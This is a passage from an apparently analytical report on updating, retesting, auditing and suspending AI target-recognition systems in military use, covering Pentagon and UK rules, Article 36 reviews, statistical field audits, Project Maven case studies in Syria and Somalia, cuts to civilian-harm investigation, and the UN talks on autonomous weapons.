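The payoffs explain how this can happen. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts its 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. If the new Marvin makes 15 errors, all on objects where the worker has learned to trust it, a worker who still accepts its answers on the same 80 objects gets 65 right and 15 wrong, and earns only 20 cents.

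The workers in the game saw the result of every decision immediately, so they could relearn. An operator who seldom finds out what an object was might keep an outdated habit for months. But an analyst can examine the photograph, while the workers had no way to judge an object by looking at it. The size of the effect in a military unit is therefore hard to predict.

Bansal and colleagues propose measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The second model was better every time, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76, which means that in the worst case it got 60% of the formerly correct cases wrong.

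This score is also an average, so it can hide the same harm. In the bus example, it could be as high as 99%, because 75 new errors are few among the 9,200 vehicles the old model got right. For buses alone, it cannot exceed 84%.

Engineers can also discourage new errors during training by changing the penalty that the optimisation procedure tries to reduce:

total penalty = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary penalty, D is the same penalty counted only on examples the old model got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those examples get. In the three prediction tasks, a moderate λ made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but requiring very high compatibility made the new model noticeably worse.

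*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user. In one of its tests, the trade-off improved by about 4% for some users and by 60% for another. A military version might give each unit a model suited to its own experience, but engineers would have to test and maintain many models.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, found that combining several image-recognition models reduces new errors after an update, but this takes more computing power, which a small drone may not have. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, trained new face-recognition models to produce features that can be compared with those stored by an older model. With such a method, engineers could replace a recognition model without recomputing the whole signature library. Neither paper studied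 the people who use the models.

### How air forces update threat libraries

Air forces have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A radar warning receiver on an aircraft compares the signals it picks up with a library of known radars, each described by characteristics such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. If an opponent changes a radar or switches it to an unfamiliar mode, the receiver may misidentify the radar or fail to identify it.

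US F-35 fighters flew near Ukraine in 2022. Their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one jet did not identify an SA-20 air defence system, although intelligence had reported one there. He thought the system might have been operating in a wartime mode that nobody had seen before.

The repair starts when a crew records and reports the strange signal. Analysts check whether the signal is real and new, since a faulty receiver or a friendly ship's radar could also explain it. Engineers then change the library and test it on the same type of receiver, using simulated signals from the new radar and the old ones. Finally, units load the new version, and crews learn what has changed. US joint doctrine on electronic warfare describes much the same sequence: determine the threat, determine the response, create the change and implement it. The response can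 also be a change of tactics, which may reach crews long before new software does.

Nearly all of this procedure would work for a learned model, including the tactical notice. A notice such as "the system labels drilling rigs as launchers; look for drill pipes" could reach every operator the same day.

Correcting a learned model differs from correcting a library, because the model has no separate entry for each object. When an engineer adds a radar to a library and its pulses are 1,000 to 1,050 microseconds apart, the engineer can search for other entries with overlapping values and concentrate the testing on those. Retraining a model can change the label it gives to any object, so engineers have to repeat the whole test.

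A signature library can provide a temporary fix. Engineers add the rig to the library, and whenever a truck closely matches it, the screen shows "possible drilling rig" instead of "rocket launcher". They can prepare the entry in days and remove it just as easily. They still need to test it on pictures of real launchers, and the truck should stay visible to the operator, because otherwise a launcher that resembles the stored rig would vanish from the screen.

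### Learning in the field or frozen releases

The Army's 1988 design for a recognizer that a technician could teach on the spot was one answer to slow updates. A modern system could go further and adjust its model every night from the day's corrections, so it might learn about a new launcher within a day of its first appearance. But if 50 vehicles each update themselves nightly, the force produces 1,500 different untested versions in a month. When one vehicle labels a bus "rocket launcher", engineers cannot tell whether the other 49 would do the same. Any mistaken operator labels also go straight into the model, and an enemy could use decoys to teach it errors.

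With frozen releases, the model stays the same until engineers test a new version and issue it to every unit. Because every unit has the same version, somebody can investigate a failure once and warn everyone. The drawback is that improvements arrive later. If the old model misses three launchers of a new type each day, it will miss 270 over a 90-day release cycle. The best schedule therefore depends on how quickly the enemy changes its equipment, and a force at war may sensibly accept a shorter test than it would in peacetime.

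A reasonable compromise is to collect corrections in the field but retrain centrally. Units could also add signatures to a local library, each with an expiry date. If a local signature expired after 14 days, engineers would have that long to test it and either add it to the main library or let it lapse.

### What a release needs

A release should identify everything that affects its output, including the model, training data, signature library and thresholds. The thresholds need particular care because a score of 0.70 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.70 from the old one. A unit that keeps its old setting could see twice as many detections, or half as many, even if the new model is better. The test record should give results by type and condition, list the groups on which performance got worse, and name the person who accepted those declines.

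Operators need a much shorter document. It might read, "The new version mislabels fewer cranes as launchers but more buses, especially in snow. It still misses launchers under nets." A notice that mentioned only "improved accuracy" would encourage operators to relax when the update has made their knowledge of the system out of date. Crews should also practise on a dozen pictures that the old and new versions label differently.

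Finally, the unit needs to be able to return to the old version. This requires keeping the old model together with its signature library and thresholds, and somebody should rehearse the switch before the release. Going back does not remove the errors that the new version has already produced. If it ran for ten days and produced 200 launcher detections a day, analysts may have 2,000 assessments to check again. They can find them quickly only if each detection is labelled with the version number of the model that produced it. Releasing the update to one unit first would reduce the number of assessments to recheck.

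### Rules on retesting

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main US rules on autonomy in weapons. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after the first round of operational testing, to make sure that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". Testers must also look for new operating states and use automated tools where feasible.

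An autonomous weapon that has passed the Pentagon's senior review needs another if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change enough to take it outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no threshold for such changes. The bus update would be a borderline case because it changes which vehicles the weapon might hit but adds no target type and leaves every safety switch working. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the requirement for urgent military need.

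Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive also requires tests to have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but fast reprogramming makes thorough retesting harder.

Much of the software that supplies targets falls outside these rules, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The directive requires retesting for a recognition model inside a missile, but apparently not for the same model in a surveillance drone or an intelligence platform, even if its detections end up on a strike list. DiNapoli likewise sees a regulatory gap for AI in target development.

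CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the directive treat software that can select and engage targets as a weapon in its own right. Its proposed definition covers only software that can do this without further human intervention, so it would exclude a system like Maven as long as a person approves every strike. The paper also says that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might include Maven. Whoever rewrites the directive would have to choose between these two standards.

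The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the new version as pending and recommended tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public.

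The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test their AI systems rigorously. It forbids companies to materially modify a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, which should rule out unannounced updates by a supplier. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods and to start exchanging data and models.

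Other Pentagon orders put more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A January order also required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September. If AI helps developers write software faster, testers will have more releases to check.

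Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for retesting and orders extra tests after a change. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, so fewer people may be available for this work.

The British rules are broader. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including AI that is not part of a weapon, such as an intelligence tool that recognises vehicles. It covers a system's whole life and calls for assurance in proportion to risk, so a project team has to judge how much retesting each update needs.

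### Legal review of modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention updates, but the International Committee of the Red Cross says in its 2006 guide to these reviews that they should also cover existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews when the military modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

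It is hard to say when an update to a learned model counts as a modification. Retraining changes millions of internal numbers but may leave the weapon's behaviour almost the same. Lawyers could not review every nightly update, but if they reviewed the weapon only when it got a new name, they would miss the bus update, which directly affects whether the weapon can distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. A force could decide in advance to send its lawyers any update that adds a type of target, extends use to a new region or raises the error rate for civilian objects by more than a fixed amount. The lawyers would need the results for each type, because the overall error rate would show only an improvement.

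It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. A state that decides such software is not covered can still apply the same review as a matter of policy.

### Human oversight in US software purchasing

Programme offices have to plan for an update before testers or lawyers receive it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard route for buying software, gives these offices guidance on planning for updates. They used a hypothetical targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They went through the documents its managers would have to write before development and rated the available guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

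Only testing received the rating "explicit", and that depended on supplementary guidance that a programme office might overlook. Human oversight, data management, traceability and maintenance after release each received "partial". On oversight, the Pentagon has published principles on accountability and on people's ability to override a system, but the pathway requires no oversight plan and sets no point at which anybody must check that operators can actually intervene. For comparison, Lugo and Davis followed an ordinary flight-planning program through the same pathway and found the guidance generally sufficient.

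Two of the gaps directly affect updates. The pathway does not specify what fall in performance should lead to retraining, or which changes to a model require a new authorisation, so an office could treat a retrained model as a routine software update. It also does not clearly require a record linking each release to its data, training settings and model. Without that record, engineers may be unable to investigate a failure or return confidently to a version that worked.

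The rating for maintenance may even be too high. It relies heavily on M-25-22, a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum that supports independent tests, rollback and performance standards for new versions. The White House describes a companion memorandum, M-25-21, as guidance for systems outside national security, and ordered a separate policy for national security systems. If M-25-22 also excludes national security systems, a targeting programme could not rely on it.

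The study is limited because one analyst assigned all the ratings, the programme was hypothetical, and the documents date from November 2025 or earlier. Real programme offices may go beyond the guidance. Lugo and Davis recommend that every AI programme define in writing, before development starts, what will trigger monitoring, retraining, rollback and a new authorisation. For the system in the farmyard case, one trigger might be a measurable rise in the number of buses it mislabels as rocket launchers.

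## Checking performance in the field and deciding when to stop

A trigger such as a rise in mislabelled buses is useful only if somebody measures how often the system mislabels buses in the field. Tests from before the release are not enough, because terrain, traffic and enemy equipment change. The log of operators' rejections is not enough either, because it contains only the errors that operators noticed. A unit has to check a sample of the system's results against independent evidence and decide beforehand which findings will make it stop using the system.

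### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the system observes 100,000 vehicles in a week and labels 1,000 of them "rocket launcher". Operators accept 900 of these detections and reject 100. An audit team picks 200 of the accepted detections at random and identifies each object from another sensor, a patrol report or later pictures, without seeing the system's label. The team finds that 20 were wrong, so its best estimate is that 10% of the accepted detections are wrong.

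A different lottery might have produced 15 errors or 26. Statisticians measure this element of luck with the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of errors in the sample and n is the number of objects checked. For 20 errors in 200, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. In about 95% of such samples, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For this sample, that range is 6% to 14%, or 6% to 15% by a more exact method. To halve the range, the team would have to check 800 objects instead of 200.

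The formula fails if the team finds no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The team can instead calculate the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)^n. For 300 checks, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of checks gives roughly the same limit. A sample of 300 with no errors is thus compatible with an error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 errors a day in a system that produces 10,000 detections a day.

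The audit also has to cover the vehicles that operators rejected and those the system never showed them. The results for the week might look like this:

| Group | Vehicles | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as launchers | 900 | 200 | 20 other vehicles | 90, probably between 55 and 135 |
| Rejected by operators | 100 | 100 | 20 launchers | 20 |
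| Never shown as launchers | 99,000 | 300 | None | Between 0 and about 990 |

The team now has a fair idea of how many accepted detections are wrong, but hardly any idea of how many launchers the system misses. The system detected about 830 launchers, of which operators accepted 810 and rejected 20. The total number of launchers could be anywhere from 830 to about 1,820, which puts the detection rate between 46% and 100%. If an analyst checked 3,000 vehicles from the last group and found no launchers, the lower limit would rise to 89%. The check would take 25 hours at 30 seconds per vehicle, and the analyst, like the model, may miss a launcher under a net.

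Some of the 200 detections will remain unidentified, and the team should record them that way, just as it should for unidentified wrecks after a strike. Replacing them with easier cases would probably make the system look better than it is.

An audit's results apply only to the system version, region and season it covered. Even regular audits are slow to reveal a change. If the team finds 20 errors in 200 one month and 30 in 200 the next, the system may have become worse, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if nothing had changed.

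### Signs of drift that need no ground truth

Between audits, software can monitor a system for changes without anyone having to check what each object was. Gaube and colleagues list several cues it can use, including departures from the system's expected pattern of outputs and differences between the conditions in training and in use.

A general fall in scores is one sign of a problem, often a change in weather or a camera fault. Suppose a lens clouds over and every score drops by 0.05. Three launchers that scored 0.90, 0.80 and 0.72 now score 0.85, 0.75 and 0.67. With a threshold of 0.70, the third disappears from the screen, but the average of the displayed scores falls only from 0.81 to 0.80. Engineers therefore need to log the scores below the threshold as well. Even a complete log would not reveal that a drilling company had moved into the region, because the system would mistake its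 rigs for launchers and keep giving them scores of 0.81.

The mix of labels might reveal the rigs, since the share of vehicles labelled "rocket launcher" would rise. But it would also rise if the enemy brought in more launchers, and no one could tell from the share alone which had happened. Changes can also cancel out. If ten launchers are hidden under nets in the week that ten rigs arrive, the share stays the same although the system is making 20 new errors.

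Operators' rejection rates can expose errors that the model makes with high confidence. If every operator starts rejecting more detections on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause. If only one does, the supervisor should talk to that operator first. A falling rate may mean that the model has improved, or that operators are tired and rejecting less. The rate cannot reveal objects that the model failed to detect, or errors that the operator also fails to notice.

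The unit also has to decide how large a shift should raise an alarm. If operators normally reject 5% of 1,000 detections a day, the daily number of rejections will vary by chance between about 36 and 64 on most days. An alarm set at those limits would go off by chance on about one day in 20. If the unit tracks 50 combinations of label and condition, it will get two or three false alarms every day, and people will soon ignore them. Limits of 29 and 71 would reduce this to about one false alarm a week across all 50, but the unit would take longer to notice smaller changes.

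Rules about what is physically possible produce fewer false alarms. A detection of a tank in the middle of a lake, or of a truck that moved 300 kilometres in an hour, is almost certainly wrong. A unit can also test the system every morning by pointing its drones at its own parked vehicles. The unit knows what these vehicles are, so a sudden change in how the system labels them points to a problem with the sensor or the model. This test would not reveal changes to the enemy's equipment, such as cages welded onto launchers.

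None of these signs measures the error rate, so when one shifts, the audit team should draw an extra sample from the affected group, for instance 100 vehicles labelled "rocket launcher" since the first snow.

### Who acts on the results

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer stop or change single outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the model or redesign the work around it. People in the compliance layer enforce rules and contracts. The main example is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient, while a clinical safety officer follows the trend across patients. A governance committee can limit the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report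 the fault to the vendor.

In a military unit, the operator who rejects the drilling rig belongs to the real-time layer. After rejecting a third rig in one shift, the operator should report the pattern to an audit team, which works with the developers in the systemic layer. Lawyers, inspectors and senior commanders make up the compliance layer. They need direct access to the audit results, because a programme office that has just released a model has an interest in playing down the model's errors.

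The framework includes a template for recording who does what. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to any military system. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The division of responsibility at Minab had a similar weakness.

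### When to restrict, withdraw or suspend

Software companies sometimes agree in advance on an "error budget", a level of failure above which they stop new releases until they find and fix the cause. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) points out that the United States has no comparable rule for civilian deaths in operations that use AI.

A unit could set an error budget for its monthly audit. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 5% and audits 200 detections a month. It would expect ten errors, though chance will sometimes produce more. If it acts only when it finds 17 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm in about one month in 40 while the true rate stays at 5%. If the true rate doubles to 10%, it will have about a four in five chance of noticing in the first month. A lower trigger would catch more real declines but also interrupt operations with more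 false alarms.

The response should match the problem. The triggers below are examples, and each force would have to choose its own numbers.

| Response | Possible trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use, for instance by hiding one label in snow | One type of object or condition exceeds its error budget, or the unit moves to a region with no local audit | The unit's commander, on the audit team's advice |
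| Withdraw a version | The new version makes more errors on civilian vehicles than the old one did in the same conditions | The office that released it |
| Suspend the system | Credible evidence of grave civilian harm linked to its output, signs of enemy tampering, or a serious fault that nobody can explain | The commander of the operation, or an inspector with independent authority |

Stopping should require less authority than restarting. An operator who sees the system label a column of buses as launchers should be able to pause that label at once and explain afterwards. Switching it back on should require someone more senior to sign a statement of what went wrong and how engineers tested the repair. Gaube and colleagues include willingness among the things an overseer needs to intervene. An officer who expects a reprimand for slowing down an operation may never use the authority to stop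 the system.

The person in charge also needs to be able to switch off a single model or label and leave the rest of the system running. Maven now handles maps and logistics as well as detections, so few commanders would turn off the whole platform over one bad model, but they would be more likely to turn off the faulty part alone. The switch also has to flag detections that the system has already sent to other units.

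Hudson proposes that Congress go further and require a system to be temporarily suspended from comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The government would also have to arrange an independent review of the data and the approval process and publicly explain the system's role. The proposal leaves hard decisions open, including what counts as a comparable mission and how to deal with an enemy that fabricates evidence. It would also need to cover databases, because the fault in the strike on the school in Minab lay in an old target record, and suspending a recognition model would not have removed it.

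Suspending a system can itself do harm if analysts must meet the same quota of targets with less help, so commanders should reduce the quota at the same time. A force could sensibly have both Hudson's rule, which takes effect only after a disaster, and an audit trigger, which can work before anybody dies.

Existing proposals are weaker. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has recommended that armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, but would not make any event an automatic reason to stop using them.

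### The Barisha strike

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an investigation into civilian harm in the early years of Project Maven. It opens with a strike in October 2019, during the US special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi, most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

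The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

If the software's label was only "vehicle", the detection was correct. An audit comparing labels with objects would count it as a success, and a valuable one, because people had overlooked the vehicle. By Barakat's account, the error was treating three labourers as a threat, and public reports don't show what evidence the commander had for doing so. An audit of strikes therefore has to examine the whole claim behind the attack, including who was in the vehicle.

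### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

The same investigation compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version, again cites Manson and dates the software's introduction at Baledogle Airbase to December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures from The Intercept's version, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

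Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes, which rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries rose from roughly one in seven (about 9 of 64) to more than one in five (at least 31 of 153), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the requirement that commanders have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more.

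The increase in strikes began before the software arrived. Amnesty International (2019) found that the United States had tripled its annual rate of attacks since April 2017, about eight months before Maven was introduced. Official figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) show 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in early 2019. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, attributed the increase to local partner forces becoming more capable and fighting more often.

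These changes make it impossible to isolate the software's effect by comparing the two periods. The rise fits Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets faster, but looser rules would probably also produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. The accuracy figures don't settle the software's effect either. According to Manson, the first models found less than 30% of objects, and sometimes less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. But developers had first trained Maven's algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the terrain there was already covered in the training data.

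Researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. With that information, they could compare strikes with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders used the software mainly for the most difficult targets.

### The argument that AI reduces harm

Supporters of these systems argue that better data and faster analysis make attacks more precise. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted statement contains no measurements.

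The argument is still plausible. People working without AI have made disastrous mistakes, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Software can search more images than any staff could, and it could alert planners to playgrounds as readily as it marks launchers. Hudson accepts that greater precision is possible in principle, but thinks it depends on the quality and age of the data and on whether people have time to challenge the output.

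A more accurate system can also lead to more deaths. Suppose 15% of strikes hit the wrong object without the software and 10% do with it. If commanders order 64 strikes without it and 153 with it, mistaken strikes rise from about 10 to 15. Palantir could correctly cite the lower error rate, and Airwars the larger number of mistaken strikes. Judging whether the software protects civilians also requires knowing how many of the additional strikes commanders would have ordered without it.

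### When nobody investigates the harm

Investigations of civilian harm are often the only source of ground truth about objects that a force has struck. Investigators compare residents' reports with strike records, and may find that a supposed launcher was a drilling rig. If nobody investigates, the strike stays in the records as a success. Suppose five of 100 strikes hit the wrong object. A well-staffed office that uncovers four of these would report an error rate of 4%. If cuts mean that it uncovers only one, the reported rate falls to 1% and the targeting system appears to have improved, although its actual error rate is still 5%.

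Something similar happened in Somalia. When Amnesty published its findings in 2019, the US government maintained that it had killed no civilians there since the escalation began. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, Africa Command admitted in April 2019, after a year of denials, that a strike at El Burr in April 2018 had killed civilians. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

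The Pentagon had been building up its ability to investigate. Its August 2022 plan set out 133 actions to prevent and respond to civilian harm. By February 2025, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. It had hired specialists and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and it was developing a shared incident database for first use in October 2025.

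That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing the centre or cutting it heavily. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the inspector general found that much of the work had already stopped. The Army ended funding for the database and for instructors who taught staff to challenge plans and avoid mistaken identifications. The centre lost many of its staff and leaders, and one command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

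The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Military officials told the inspector general that the cuts also endanger missions, because misidentified targets waste munitions. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and said the department still meets its legal obligations.

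The 2022 plan called for standard terms for levels of certainty, so that operations and intelligence staff would mean the same thing by a word such as "probable". The inspector general judged that the Joint Staff's work on these terms fell short of what the plan intended. The Joint Staff disputed this finding too. Without common terms, the people planning a strike can miss the doubts an analyst reported about a recognition system's detection.

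On the day the inspector general's analysis became public, the top US commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped to corroborate such reports. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

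Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has since developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant may well help a small staff sort through reports, but if it relies on the same records that led to a strike, it may repeat their errors. Somebody still has to find witnesses and compare their accounts with the military's.

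The Pentagon can still investigate when it has to. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) says the Pentagon accepted that toll, from two strikes in Yemen in 2025, in a report that Congress requires. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, notes that dozens of other victims from that year remain unaccounted for. The cuts may be partly reversible. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program*, found that all the top commanders the defense secretary polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme intact, and that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

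### The United Nations talks

On 21 November 2026, the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems. A Group of Governmental Experts will draft the rules in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make them binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

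The experts' draft as it stood in December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS (2026), would require states to make sure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy or disable itself. States would also have to limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". That would probably rule out a weapon that learned a new type of target during a mission. The draft does not define "timely", which matters a great deal for a weapon that can attack within seconds.

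In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to keep the existing elements as a baseline and not to narrow the definition of the weapons they cover. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to retain the requirements that a weapon can be deactivated and that only a human can change its targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, but they did not all agree on the effect of its wording. In another transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control of a weapon.

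The definition covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept therefore concluded that the rules would not cover target identification systems such as Maven. This would leave much the same gap as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers a recognition model inside a missile but apparently not one that only supplies a target list.
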